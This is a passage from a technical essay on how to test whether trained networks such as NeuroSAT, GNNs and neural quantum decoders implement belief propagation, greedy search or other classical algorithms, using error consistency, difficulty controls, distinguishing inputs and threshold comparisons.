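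According to a stronger version of the argument, which does not require exact answers, a sigmoid transformer performs belief propagation (BP) on a graph implicit in its weights, whatever those weights are. Each position in the sequence is a variable in this graph, the attention weights define the edges, and the feed-forward weights define the factors. A forward pass through a layer is then one round of weighted BP on the graph, because the graph is defined to copy the layer's operations.

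Even if every step of the construction is correct, it applies equally to a network with random weights, one that has learned to solve Max-Cut, and one that has learned to find the worst possible cut. This is what Zhang and colleagues call a generic reading. A trained network "does BP on its implicit graph" with probability one under every hypothesis about what training produced, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is also one.

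The implicit graph also need not resemble the graph of the problem. Attention weights depend on the input, so the edges can change between formulas and between layers, and they need not depend on which variables share a clause. Anyone making a claim about a particular trained network has to fix the graph beforehand, using either the formula or the known tree, and then specify which message each edge should carry after each round. The hidden states might not contain those messages.

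## Whether the network and the algorithm fail on the same instances

Good solvers all do well on easy instances, so it is more useful to compare their failures. If a network implements belief propagation (BP), it should fail on roughly the same instances as BP. Checking this requires only the outputs, but it is easy to read too much into the result, because solvers that use unrelated methods can share many failures, and two runs of the same randomized algorithm can share surprisingly few.

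### Error consistency

Error consistency measures how far two solvers fail on the same instances beyond what their accuracies alone predict. It is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Observed agreement is the share of instances that both solvers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were independent, $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ for accuracies $a$ and $b$. Kappa is 1 if the solvers fail on exactly the same instances, 0 if their errors are independent, and negative if they share fewer failures than expected by chance. Two solvers that are each 95% accurate and agree on 97% of instances have a kappa of $(0.97 - 0.905)/0.095 \approx 0.68$.

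Geirhos and colleagues introduced the measure when they compared image classifiers with people, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and sorted it into one of 16 categories. They tested 16 standard convolutional networks on the same pictures, along with CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system. Most of the pictures were deliberately unusual: 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes, and 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

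On the images with conflicting shape and texture, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network without recurrence, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S. But the kappa between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711. The highest kappa for any pair of networks was 0.793, between one with 121 layers and one with 18.

The low values are more useful here. If people and ResNet-50 used the same procedure, their failures should overlap more than this, so Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the two very likely work differently. They also took the high values to mean that the networks use fairly similar strategies. That may be broadly true, since all the networks learned from the same image collection, but it is far from showing that networks of 18 and 121 layers have matching intermediate steps. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors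 necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. The gap between people and machines has persisted in newer tests. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45.

Kappa still depends on accuracy, despite the correction. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if one solver never fails, kappa is zero whatever the other does. More generally, two solvers with very different accuracies can't have a high kappa, because the weaker one must fail on many instances that the stronger one solves. When the accuracies are equal, kappa can be read as the share of answers that one solver would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed overlap.

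Kappa is also noisy. If two solvers each fail on 50 of 1,000 formulas and 25 of those failures coincide, kappa is 0.47. Five more shared failures would raise it to 0.58, and five fewer would lower it to 0.37. Klein and colleagues computed confidence intervals for 52 image classifiers and found that the gap between people and machines held up, but many differences between individual networks did not. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%. This is easy for satisfiability, since anyone can generate more formulas and make them larger until accuracy drops.

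### Shared difficulty without a shared algorithm

Suppose 90% of the test instances are easy and both solvers always get them right. The other 10% are hard, and each solver gets half of these right, independently of the other. Both solvers are then 95% accurate. They agree on all the easy instances and on half of the hard ones, which is 95% of the total, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.47$$

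The two solvers share only that the same instances are hard for both, yet on the copying interpretation, one might as well have copied nearly half of its answers from the other. Within the hard group, each solver is right half the time, and the observed and expected agreement are both one half, so kappa is zero.

The same thing happens whenever difficulty varies. Let $s$ be the probability that a solver gets a particular instance right, let this probability be the same for both solvers, and let their errors on each instance be independent. Then

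$$\kappa = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of $s$ over the test set. Any spread in difficulty makes kappa positive. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) derives a related identity for comparisons between a vision model and a panel of people: error consistency is a rescaled covariance between the model's correctness and the share of people who get each item right. So it measures whether the model finds the same items hard, which is a much weaker property than working the same way.

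Real test sets can be close to the worked example. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) reports that 46.0% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard image collection, were classified correctly by every network examined, and 11.5% were misclassified by every one. Differences between the networks became pronounced only after both groups were removed. Two classifiers that were each right on an independently chosen random half of the remaining images would still have a kappa of about 0.52 on the full set.

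Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested for the same confound in language models. Earlier work had found that these models agree more than their accuracies predict. Jo and colleagues fitted a psychometric model that gives each question a difficulty and each language model an ability, then measured the remaining agreement. Their data covered 72 language models on 14,042 questions and 451 models on 11,994 harder ones. Accounting for difficulty substantially reduced the excess agreement, and for some pairs of models changed it from strongly positive to slightly negative.

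This correction can also remove too much. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, which are classifiers built from decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When the forests were analysed on their own, they seemed to have no excess agreement, because the estimated difficulty of each case was its difficulty *for random forests*. The excess appeared once other kinds of classifier were included in the analysis. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can fully explain any pattern of shared failures. The experimenter therefore has to define difficulty specifically and measure it without using the two solvers being compared.

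### Controls for the comparison

For Boolean formulas, plausible measures of difficulty include the ratio of clauses to variables, the number of satisfying assignments, and the time that an unrelated exact solver needs. One can then compare the network's failures with the algorithm's separately within each band of difficulty. The bands have to be narrow because variation in difficulty within a band raises kappa again, though even narrow bands leave some variation, since no single number captures everything that makes a formula hard.

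Comparing the network with rival algorithms helps explain any remaining overlap in failures. If the network has a kappa of 0.5 with BP, and also with WalkSAT and with rounding of a semidefinite relaxation, the overlap probably comes from formulas that are hard for everything. If it has a kappa of 0.5 with BP and 0.1 with the other two, at similar accuracies, that is some evidence for BP over those two algorithms, but a relative of BP that fails on the same formulas could match the network equally well.

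A raw kappa should also be compared with the highest value a perfect implementation could be expected to reach. Suppose WalkSAT, stopped after a fixed number of flips, always solves the easy formulas and solves each hard one half the time. Two runs of WalkSAT with different random numbers then reproduce the worked example exactly, with a kappa of 0.47 overall and zero among the hard formulas. A network that implemented WalkSAT perfectly couldn't be expected to score higher, so a kappa of zero among the hard formulas would not be evidence against it. When the candidate algorithm is randomized, the experimenter should measure kappa between runs of the algorithm, and compare the network's failures with how often it fails on each formula over many runs.

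The network needs a similar check, which is to retrain it from different initial weights and see how consistently this architecture and training data lead to the same failures. If retrained copies have a kappa of 0.9 with each other but only 0.5 with BP at about the same accuracy, the network has stable weaknesses that BP doesn't share. If the copies reach only 0.5 with each other, 0.5 with BP is about as high as one could expect.

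A network with fixed weights can also fail on different instances from run to run. Hůla and colleagues ran their simplified NeuroSAT from different random starting vectors. On formulas that encode partly filled 9×9 Latin squares, it solved 47.5% with one start and 96% with 32, so most of the failures from one start depended on the starting vector. On random 40-variable formulas, the share solved rose only from 79.8% to 89.1%, so slightly more than half of the failures remained after 32 starts. These persistent failures are the ones worth comparing with BP's.

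All these comparisons reduce each answer to right or wrong, which discards most of the information in an assignment. Suppose two solvers fail on the same formula of 200 clauses, each leaving one clause violated. If they were equally likely to violate any clause, independently of each other, they would violate the same one with probability 1/200. Repeated matches of this kind would be much stronger evidence than shared failure alone. The experimenter can also count the variables on which the two failed assignments differ. But some clauses are harder to satisfy than others and some variables have almost forced values, so the rivals are needed here too, to show how often unrelated solvers make the same mistake.

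*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes a similar change for multiple-choice questions. It extends error consistency to account for which wrong option each language model picks and the probability it gives each option. The chance correction accounts for the number of wrong options, since two wrong answers are less likely to match by luck on a ten-option question than on a three-option one.

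When answers are numerical, errors can also be compared by size and direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 language models on questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.827 across pairs of models, or around 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme cases. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. Similar training text or the wording of the questions could produce this correlation, so even errors in the same direction don't have to come from the same procedure.

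### Near-optimal decoders that fail on different inputs

Error-correction decoders are good for studying these problems in real data because they are highly accurate and researchers can simulate millions of test cases. A quantum computer can protect one logical bit by spreading it over many physical ones and repeatedly measuring parity checks. The decoder uses the results to predict whether the logical bit has flipped.

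In *CoDecoder*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared a small convolutional network with correlated matching on the same million simulated runs. Matching looks for the most plausible set of physical errors that explains the checks, and the correlated version adds a pass that accounts for links between two types of error.

| Outcome | All runs | The network's least confident runs |
|---|---|---|
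| Total | 1,000,000 | 19,405 |
| Only the network fails | 5,416 | 4,060 |
| Only correlated matching fails | 3,834 | 1,556 |
| Both fail | 2,715 | 1,326 |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The network and correlated matching agree on 99.1% of all runs, but correlated matching is correct on about two thirds of the runs where the network fails. They still fail together far more often than chance would predict, which is on only about 53 runs if their errors were independent. Among the runs where the network was least confident, they failed together on 1,326, compared with about 800 expected by chance. Restricting the comparison to these hard cases therefore removes most, but not all, of the apparent similarity.

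The network's own confidence defines this band, so it doesn't cleanly separate runs by difficulty. The remaining 98% of runs have a kappa of 0.43, which is higher than the overall figure, probably because they combine a very large number of nearly certain cases with a few that are still hard.

To see what the failures have in common, Guang and colleagues also measured how strongly plain matching, without the extra pass, favored the correct answer over the wrong one in each run. The median margin was 10.4 on a typical run, but only 0.9 on runs where the network alone failed and 0.7 where correlated matching alone failed. Both decoders fail mostly when the evidence is almost balanced, and any reasonable decoder would have trouble there, however it works.

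Plain matching can also serve as a rival candidate in this comparison. From the failure rates that Guang and colleagues report, its kappa with correlated matching is only about 0.25, so two versions of the same algorithm seem less alike than correlated matching and the neural network. This is partly because plain matching fails more than three times as often as correlated matching, which by itself limits their kappa to about 0.45. The limit for the network and correlated matching is 0.89, so ranking candidates by raw kappa would be misleading here.

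Others have put such differences to use. Sheth, Jafarzadeh and Gheorghiu (2019), in *Neural ensemble decoding for topological quantum error-correcting codes*, trained a network to choose between matching and a second decoder for each pattern of checks. On their smallest code, this raised the pseudo-threshold, the physical error rate below which the code is worth using, by 38.4% over matching alone. This helped only because the second decoder was sometimes right where matching was wrong. For classical codes, *Finite Alphabet Iterative Decoders, Part II* (2012) selects a set of iterative decoders that together correct error patterns near the structures that most often make such decoders fail. Even closely related decoders can fail on different inputs, so a mismatch with one version of an algorithm may be weak evidence of a mismatch with another.

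### NeuroSAT and plain belief propagation

Hůla and colleagues compared their NeuroSAT directly with BP in a supplement to their paper, whose main evidence concerns SDP relaxations. All the formulas were satisfiable, and solving one meant finding a satisfying assignment. The network ran from a single start, without decimation, and BP ran once for at most 1,000 iterations. The last two columns below can be calculated from the solve rates.

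| Formulas | Number | Solved by NeuroSAT | Solved by plain BP | Solved by NeuroSAT but not BP, at least | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 40 variables | 5,000 | 80.0% | 42.34% | 37.5% | 0.31 |
| Latin squares, 9×9 | 200 | 47.5% | 15.0% | 32.5% | 0.33 |
| Latin squares, 8×8 | 200 | 56.5% | 32.5% | 24.0% | 0.54 |
| Logical circuits | 344 | 85.2% | 0.5% | 84.7% | 0.002 |
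| Sudoku, 9×9 | 200 | 17.5% | 6% | 11.5% | 0.46 |

The network solved exactly 3,990 of the random formulas, slightly below the rounded 80.0%, and BP solved 2,117. The network therefore solved at least 1,873 formulas that BP did not. The exact number is unknown because Hůla and colleagues report only totals, not which formulas each method solved. The circuits don't require a per-formula record, since BP fails on practically all of them and its failures therefore can't explain which ones the network gets wrong.

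This rules out a single run of plain BP as a description of how the network gets its answers. If the network ran this version of BP with occasional errors, it would have to make errors on more than a third of the random formulas, and nearly all of those errors would have to happen to produce a satisfying assignment, which isn't believable.

But plain BP is a weak opponent, because it estimates how often each variable is true across all satisfying assignments. As on the five-vertex ring, such beliefs can be correct and still not give a solution.

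Take a formula on three variables, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Each pair of variables has a clause that is the "or" of the two, and a fourth clause is the "or" of all three negations. The first three clauses require at least two of the variables to be true, and the last one forbids all three from being true. Each variable is true in two of the three satisfying assignments, so the exact probability that it is true is ⅔. Rounding these probabilities sets all three variables to true, which violates the last clause.

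Decimation fixes this. Once $x_1$ is true, exactly one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ has to be true, and choosing either one settles the other. *Cavity Method* (2014), a set of lecture notes, reports results on random formulas with 5,000 variables. With three literals per clause, BP converged up to about 3.85 clauses per variable, and when it converged, BP with decimation almost always found a satisfying assignment. With four literals per clause, BP usually converged up to a ratio of about 10.3, but decimation succeeded only up to about 9.25. These figures don't carry over directly to NeuroSAT's random formulas, which are much smaller and mix clauses of different lengths, but they show that "BP" can mean solvers with very different success rates, even when the message updates are the same. Hůla and colleagues describe BP with decimation but did not include it in the comparison.

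A learned variant of BP also remains possible. *NSNet* (2022) presents a network that keeps a vector for every message and combines messages in the same pattern as BP. It becomes exactly BP if each message is a single number and the right fixed functions replace the learned ones. After the network was trained on the true probabilities, its rounded assignments solved many more formulas than plain BP did. A network that had learned an improved form of BP might therefore show a large advantage over plain BP. As with OptGNN, though, training may have moved NSNet's weights away from the algorithm.

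The comparison would be more informative if BP and decimation were run on the same 5,000 formulas, with a record of which ones each method failed to solve. If the accuracies were close, kappa would no longer have a ceiling of 0.31, and the formulas that only one method solved would be worth examining individually.

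## Instances on which the candidate algorithms give different answers

Running the candidate algorithms before the network makes the comparison much more efficient. Classical solvers take little compute, so an experimenter can run two of them on very many instances and keep only those on which their answers differ. Suppose they differ on one formula in 1,000, so that 10,000 formulas provide about ten useful ones. If the network returns its algorithm's answer 95% of the time, each of the ten shifts the odds by a factor of 19 toward the algorithm whose answer the network matches. If the network then agrees with the first algorithm on seven and with the second on three, the evidence favors the first by $19^4$, or about 130,000 to one.

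This is optimistic, because formulas on which two good algorithms disagree tend to be hard, and the network probably makes more mistakes on them. If it returns its algorithm's answer on only 60% of these formulas, each formula shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, and the same split shifts them by a factor of about five. It is better to find inputs on which the candidates disagree by a wide margin and for a known reason.

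### A loop of three variables

Belief propagation is exact on trees, so the smallest graph on which it can be inexact is a triangle. In this example, three variables each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, and each pair is connected by a coupling $J$ with $\tanh J = 0.5$. Only the first variable has evidence, $h$, with $\tanh h = 0.5$.

The exact probability that the first variable is $+1$ is $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$, however strong the couplings are, because the other two variables have no evidence of their own. The second variable depends on the first directly and through the third. With $t = \tanh J$, the correlation between the first two variables in a triangle without evidence is $(t + t^2)/(1 + t^3) = 2/3$. Multiplying this by the evidence of 0.5 gives the second variable an average value of $1/3$, so its probability of being $+1$ is 0.667. The third variable has the same probability by symmetry.

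BP sends the evidence around the loop and counts it again when it comes back. Let $a$ be the hyperbolic tangent of the message from the first variable to the second. Each further edge halves it, so it returns to the first variable as $a/4$, which BP treats as fresh evidence. Once the messages settle,

$$a = 0.5\cdot\frac{0.5 + a/4}{1 + a/8},\qquad\text{so}\qquad a^2 + 7a - 2 = 0\quad\text{and}\quad a \approx 0.275$$

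The same thing happens in the other direction, so the first variable receives its own evidence back twice, which raises its belief from 0.75 to 0.798. For comparison, the last column below gives the answer of naive mean field, a cruder method in which each variable responds to the average values of its neighbors.

| Probability of +1 | Exact | BP | Naive mean field |
|---|---|---|---|
| First variable | 0.750 | 0.798 | 0.932 |
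| Second and third variables | 0.667 | 0.699 | 0.847 |

One input separates all three methods if the network reports probabilities and its errors are small compared with the gaps between the methods' answers. The experimenter can also widen these gaps. If $\tanh J$ is 0.8, the exact answer for the first variable is still 0.75, but BP's belief is 0.936.

If the network reports only the more likely value of each variable, the triangle cannot distinguish the three methods, because they all return $+1$ everywhere. Exact inference and BP give different answers if a fourth variable is attached to the second with the original coupling of $\tanh J = 0.5$ and given opposing evidence with $\tanh h = -0.18$. The triangle's true influence on the fourth variable has a hyperbolic tangent of 0.167, which is too weak to outweigh that evidence, but BP overestimates it as 0.191, which is strong enough. The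 exact probability that the fourth variable is $+1$ is 0.493 and BP's belief is 0.506, so their rounded answers are opposite. The margin is tiny, so a real test would need stronger couplings or many such inputs.

### Max-Cut graphs on which rounding loses

An integrality gap alone doesn't make the Goemans-Williamson algorithm's output differ from another algorithm's. The five-vertex ring has a relaxed value of 4.52 and a best cut of 4, yet hyperplane rounding always finds a best cut there, as it does on every ring with an odd number $n$ of vertices. Neighboring vectors are $180(1 - 1/n)$ degrees apart, so a random hyperplane separates them with probability $1 - 1/n$ and cuts $n - 1$ edges on average. That is the maximum, so every rounding must achieve it.

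Rounding falls short of the best cut when that cut is better than the angles between the vectors indicate. Howard Karloff constructed graphs with this property in *How Good Is the Goemans-Williamson MAX CUT Algorithm?* (1999). A small example has 924 vertices, one for each way to choose six objects out of twelve, and 16,632 edges, each joining two choices that have exactly one object in common.

A very good cut is easy to describe: pick one object and put all the choices that contain it on the same side. Two adjacent choices have one object in common and leave one object out altogether. Their edge stays uncut only if the picked object is one of these two, so the cut contains ten twelfths of the edges, or 13,860. Every vertex has 36 neighbors and the smallest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix is −24, which limits the relaxed value to

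$$\frac{16{,}632}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{24}{36}\Big) = 13{,}860$$

So this cut is optimal, and there is no integrality gap at all.

The relaxation also has a symmetric optimal solution. It gives each choice a vector of twelve coordinates, with $+1/\sqrt{12}$ for each object in the choice and $-1/\sqrt{12}$ for each of the rest. Adjacent vectors agree in two coordinates and differ in ten, so their inner product is $-2/3$ and the angle between them is 131.8 degrees. A random hyperplane separates them with probability 0.732, so it cuts about 12,179 edges on average, or 0.8787 of the optimum. Larger graphs of this kind bring the ratio arbitrarily close to the guarantee of 0.8786.

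The prediction depends on the solver as well as the rounding. The one-object cut is an optimal solution of the relaxation, with all the vectors along one line, and if a solver returned it, rounding would give the same cut. An interior-point solver tends toward the symmetric solution, while a gradient solver could end at others, depending on where it starts. People also often draw many hyperplanes and keep the best cut, which improves on the average. But *On the Optimality of the Random Hyperplane Rounding Technique for MAX CUT* (2002), by Uriel Feige and Gideon Schechtman, gives graphs and optimal vectors for which even the best hyperplane produces a cut only about 0.878 times the optimum.

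Feige and Schechtman also proved that the integrality gap can be this large. On some graphs built from points on a high-dimensional sphere, the best cut is only about 0.878 of the relaxed value. The worst ratio known before was 0.8845, for the five-vertex ring. The sphere graphs are poor tests of outputs, though, because rounding comes close to the best cut on them. A network that cut 13,860 edges of the 924-vertex graph would not be rounding the symmetric vectors. A result near 12,179 would be evidence for rounding only if local search and the other candidate algorithms cut clearly more or fewer edges.

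### Random formulas near the satisfiability threshold

An experimenter can make random formulas gradually harder by raising their density, the number of clauses per variable. With three literals per clause, large formulas stop being satisfiable at a density of about 4.27, and most algorithms stop finding solutions at somewhat lower densities. An algorithm's failure point is the density beyond which it no longer solves large satisfiable formulas in reasonable time. At densities between two algorithms' failure points, a network that implements one algorithm should solve such formulas, and a network that implements the other should fail.

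The number of clauses per variable at which WalkSAT starts to fail depends on its settings. In *Focused Local Search for Random 3-Satisfiability*, Seitz, Alava and Orponen ran it on formulas with 100,000 variables, with a limit of 80,000 flips per variable. When the probability $p$ of a random flip was 0.45, the solution time grew in proportion to the size of the formula up to about 4.1 clauses per variable. This linear growth held beyond 4.2 at $p = 0.57$, the best setting they found, but seemed to end before 3.9 at $p = 0.65$. The simplest version, which always flips a random variable from an unsatisfied clause, needs exponential time above about 2.7 clauses per variable. *Solving satisfiability problems by fluctuations* also reports this figure.

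The order in which BP with decimation fixes variables matters. With four literals per clause, *Solving Constraint Satisfaction Problems through Belief Propagation-guided decimation* (2007) conjectures a failure point of about 8.05 for a random order, and notes that starting with the most strongly biased variables is more efficient. *The decimation process in random k-SAT* (2011) cites experiments in which a plain version reached 9.05, a version with a different decimation rule reached 9.24, and survey propagation reached 9.73. With three literals per clause, the lecture notes *Cavity Method* give a limit of about 3.85 for BP with decimation, and *A better algorithm for random k-SAT* (2009) cites experiments in which survey propagation reached 4.2.

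*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* estimates the failure points of both neural and classical solvers by finding the density at which each solver's success curves for different formula sizes cross. Its networks include a NeuroSAT trained without labels and QuerySAT, a later relative of NeuroSAT. Its classical solvers include focused Metropolis search, a local search much like WalkSAT, and simulated annealing, a local search that becomes less random as it runs.

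| Solver | Three literals per clause | Four literals per clause |
|---|---|---|
| WalkSAT, always a random flip | 2.7 | |
| WalkSAT, $p = 0.57$ | above 4.2 | |
| BP with decimation | about 3.85 | 9.05 to 9.24 |
| Survey propagation with decimation | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| NeuroSAT, trained without labels | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 |
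| Satisfiability threshold | 4.27 | 9.93 |

The solvers differ more in the four-literal column. QuerySAT and simulated annealing have the same failure point with three literals per clause, but their failure points are 0.4 apart with four. On satisfiable formulas of up to 256 variables, the gap between the shares solved by QuerySAT and focused Metropolis search also widens. They solved 92% and almost 100% with three literals, and 67% and 95% with four.

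*Concept Learning in the Wild* reports success at each density for a NeuroSAT trained in the original way, on formulas of 10 to 40 variables. The test formulas had 500 to 2,000 variables, and the network ran for 500 rounds. The table also includes two simplified networks from the same paper. One replaces the LSTMs with a simpler recurrent unit. The other is simpler still and learned to reproduce a compressed version of NeuroSAT's hidden vectors.

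| Clauses per variable | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 100% | 67% | 48% | 58% | 43% |
| Simpler recurrent unit | 96% | 70% | 32% | 63% | 26% |
| Simplest version | 75% | 45% | 32% | 23% | 16% |

NeuroSAT's success starts to fall somewhere between 3.8 and 4.0. BP with decimation and WalkSAT with $p = 0.65$ both reach their limits in that range, so the position of the drop doesn't distinguish between them. It is evidence against WalkSAT at its best setting, which almost always solves large formulas at 4.2. But that comparison isn't quite fair, because WalkSAT had up to 80,000 flips per variable and NeuroSAT had 500 rounds. A fairer test would stop WalkSAT after a similar amount of work.

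The rise from 48% to 58% between 4.1 and 4.2 is odd, because denser formulas should be harder. The test set had 400 formulas at each density, so chance would usually move each figure by only two or three points. The network with the simpler recurrent unit rose more on the same data, from 32% to 63%. The most likely explanation is that the formulas at 4.2 happened to be easier than those at 4.1, so this is another example of shared difficulty.

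At a density of 4.25, NeuroSAT solved 43% of the formulas and the two simplified networks solved 26% and 16%, although *Concept Learning in the Wild* describes their accuracy as identical to NeuroSAT's. On planted formulas, which are built by choosing an assignment and including only clauses it satisfies, NeuroSAT solved 100% at every density from 4.5 to 15.5, and the simplified networks solved nearly all.

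Dense planted formulas are easy because each literal is more likely to be true than false under the planted assignment. A three-literal clause has eight possible patterns of negation. The planted assignment satisfies seven of them, and any given literal is true in four of those seven. At 15 clauses per variable, a variable appears in about 45 clauses, and setting it to whichever value makes more of its literals true gives the planted value about five times in six. Any sensible procedure can find a satisfying assignment from that starting point, so perfect success on these formulas is poor evidence that a network implements any particular one.

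Other families of formulas differ just as much in how well they distinguish the candidate algorithms. *WalkSAT is linear on random 2-SAT* (2024) proves that WalkSAT takes linear expected time on random formulas with two literals per clause, at every density up to the satisfiability threshold. It therefore has no failure point below the threshold to compare with a network's. XORSAT formulas are at the other extreme. Each clause fixes whether an odd or even number of its variables are true, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, solves all such formulas efficiently.

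XORSAT is much harder for BP, because a variable that the equations don't force is true in exactly half of the solutions. The beliefs therefore favor neither value, and decimation sets the variable at random unless its earlier choices have already forced it. *Belief Propagation Guided Decimation on Random k-XORSAT* (Chatterjee, Coja-Oghlan et al., 2025) derives an explicit density up to which this works with positive probability and beyond which it almost surely fails. A network that kept solving large formulas above that density would not be running BP with decimation.

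### Why different algorithms fail at the same point

A shared failure point is not strong evidence that a network implements a particular algorithm, because large groups of algorithms fail together for reasons that have to do with the problem. One reason is the overlap gap property, which *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) explains in detail. A problem has this property if any two near-optimal solutions are either close together or far apart. For example, two near-optimal solutions to a problem with 1,000 variables might differ in fewer than 100 variables or in more than 300, but never in 200.

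Because of this gap, a stable algorithm, one whose answer changes only a little when the input changes a little, can't reliably find near-optimal solutions. Suppose we turn one random instance into an unrelated one in small steps and run the algorithm after each. Good solutions to the two instances are far apart, so the algorithm's answer must move far from its first answer. If each step changes at most 50 variables in the answer, the difference from the first answer can't jump from below 100 variables to above 300, so some answer must differ from the first in between 100 and 300 variables. For many random problems, the gap also holds between solutions to different instances in such a sequence, so that answer and the first can't both be near-optimal.

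The argument applies to any stable algorithm, regardless of how it works. *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Independent Sets* (2025) lists local algorithms, approximate message passing, low-degree polynomials and shallow Boolean circuits among the stable methods. If a network and BP both fail where the gap begins, the likelihood ratio between BP and any other stable candidate is one, because that candidate would have failed there too.

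GNNs belong to this group if their number of rounds is fixed, because each vertex's answer then depends only on its neighborhood. *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks* (Gamarnik, 2023) applies this to independent sets, which are sets of vertices with no edges between them. In a random graph where every vertex has $d$ neighbors, with $d$ large, the largest independent set contains a fraction of about $2\log d/d$ of the vertices. A GNN with a fixed number of rounds finds a set at most half that size, whatever its weights or vector size. The simplest greedy algorithm, which keeps adding a random vertex and deleting its neighbors, also reaches half. Greedy algorithms aren't stable, so methods outside the group can also stop at half the maximum size.

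Random formulas with many literals per clause follow a similar pattern. With $k$ literals, the satisfiability threshold is about $2^k \ln 2$ clauses per variable, but known efficient algorithms succeed only up to about $(2^k/k)\ln k$. For $k = 10$ these expressions are about 710 and 236. Gamarnik's survey lists proofs that survey propagation, a variant of WalkSAT and several families of local algorithms fail beyond the lower of these densities when $k$ is large. *On Belief Propagation Guided Decimation for Random k-SAT* (Coja-Oghlan, 2010) proved that BP with decimation fails at an even lower density, proportional to $2^k/k$. For large $k$, then, formulas from the range where BP with decimation fails and some other algorithms succeed would separate them.

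Community detection has a shared limit for a different reason. Suppose a graph hides two equal groups, and a vertex has on average $p$ neighbors in its own group and $q$ in the other. Finding the groups better than by guessing is possible only if

$$(p - q)^2 > p + q$$

If vertices have three neighbors on average, more than about 2.37 of those must, on average, be in the vertex's own group for any method to find the groups. BP works right down to this limit. *Spectral redemption in clustering sparse networks* (Krzakala, Moore and colleagues, 2013) reported that a spectral method, which reads the groups from an eigenvector of a matrix, does too. Below the limit the graph doesn't contain enough information, so a network's failure there doesn't show which algorithm it uses. Above it, the two methods label slightly different shares of the vertices correctly, and those differences are more useful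 than the limit for telling the methods apart.

Some problems with the overlap-gap property are still easy to solve. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) shows this for finding a shortest path in a random graph, and XORSAT is another example. The theorems for GNNs assume that the number of rounds stays fixed as the graph grows. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* points out that this assumption does not hold for its networks, which run for twice as many rounds as there are variables.

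Knowing which algorithms an architecture could run gives little help in choosing among the candidates. In *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, Chen and Yang (2019) argue that a GNN can't imitate solvers that rewrite the formula as they go, and they construct updates that would let a GNN imitate WalkSAT. Their construction flips the literal with the largest message in the whole formula, but an ordinary round of message passing can't find that literal because it combines only neighboring nodes. Even a correct construction would show only that a GNN could run WalkSAT with some choice of weights.

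### Greedy algorithms and independent sets

In 2022 a team at Amazon published a graph neural network for Max-Cut and independent sets. They reported that it matched or beat existing solvers and scaled to millions of variables. *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2022) compared it with a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the vertex with the fewest remaining neighbors to the set and deletes those neighbors. On random graphs with five neighbors per vertex, the greedy algorithm found independent sets 6% larger than the network's. On graphs with a million vertices, it was more than 10,000 times faster.

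In *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), who designed the GNN, changed the type of GNN and increased the penalty for including two adjacent vertices. On graphs with three neighbors per vertex, the new version found sets whose size was about 0.947 times the best known upper bound, the same as the greedy algorithm. Although the scores matched, the designers argued that the two methods work very differently, because the GNN updates all vertices at once while the greedy algorithm picks them one at a time.

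Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had already argued that these graphs are a poor test. On graphs with three neighbors per vertex, BP with a reinforcement term reaches 0.987 of the bound, close to the estimated optimum of 0.990, so the problem is probably easy. They expect it to become much harder above 16 neighbors per vertex, where large independent sets fall into separate clusters, and suggest testing on graphs with 20 and 100. Gamarnik agreed, arguing that a GNN with two rounds can't beat greedy algorithms on graphs of large degree. His theorem may not strictly cover this GNN, because its designers optimize its weights separately for each graph, so the weights can depend on distant parts of the graph.

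*Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) later compared choices instead of scores. It examined LTFT, a network that builds an independent set one vertex at a time, as the greedy algorithm does. On most random graphs with an average of at least 30 neighbors per vertex, LTFT picked a vertex with the fewest remaining neighbors in more than 85% of rounds. Where it did so less often, it found smaller sets than the greedy algorithm. Agreement on choices is much better evidence than equal scores, because each run provides hundreds of choices that could have differed from the greedy algorithm's. The evidence would be stronger with a baseline for how often another sensible rule picks such a vertex, since several vertices often tie for the fewest neighbors and that rule would sometimes pick one of them too.

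Most solvers don't build their sets one vertex at a time. For these, Wu and colleagues arranged the finished set's vertices in the most greedy-like order they could find. The best solvers depart from greedy choices in the first third of this order and mostly follow them later. This pattern appears in a local search solver, a random sampling solver and LwD, the best of the learned solvers in most of their tests. So good solutions can share even a detailed pattern of choices when different algorithms produced them.

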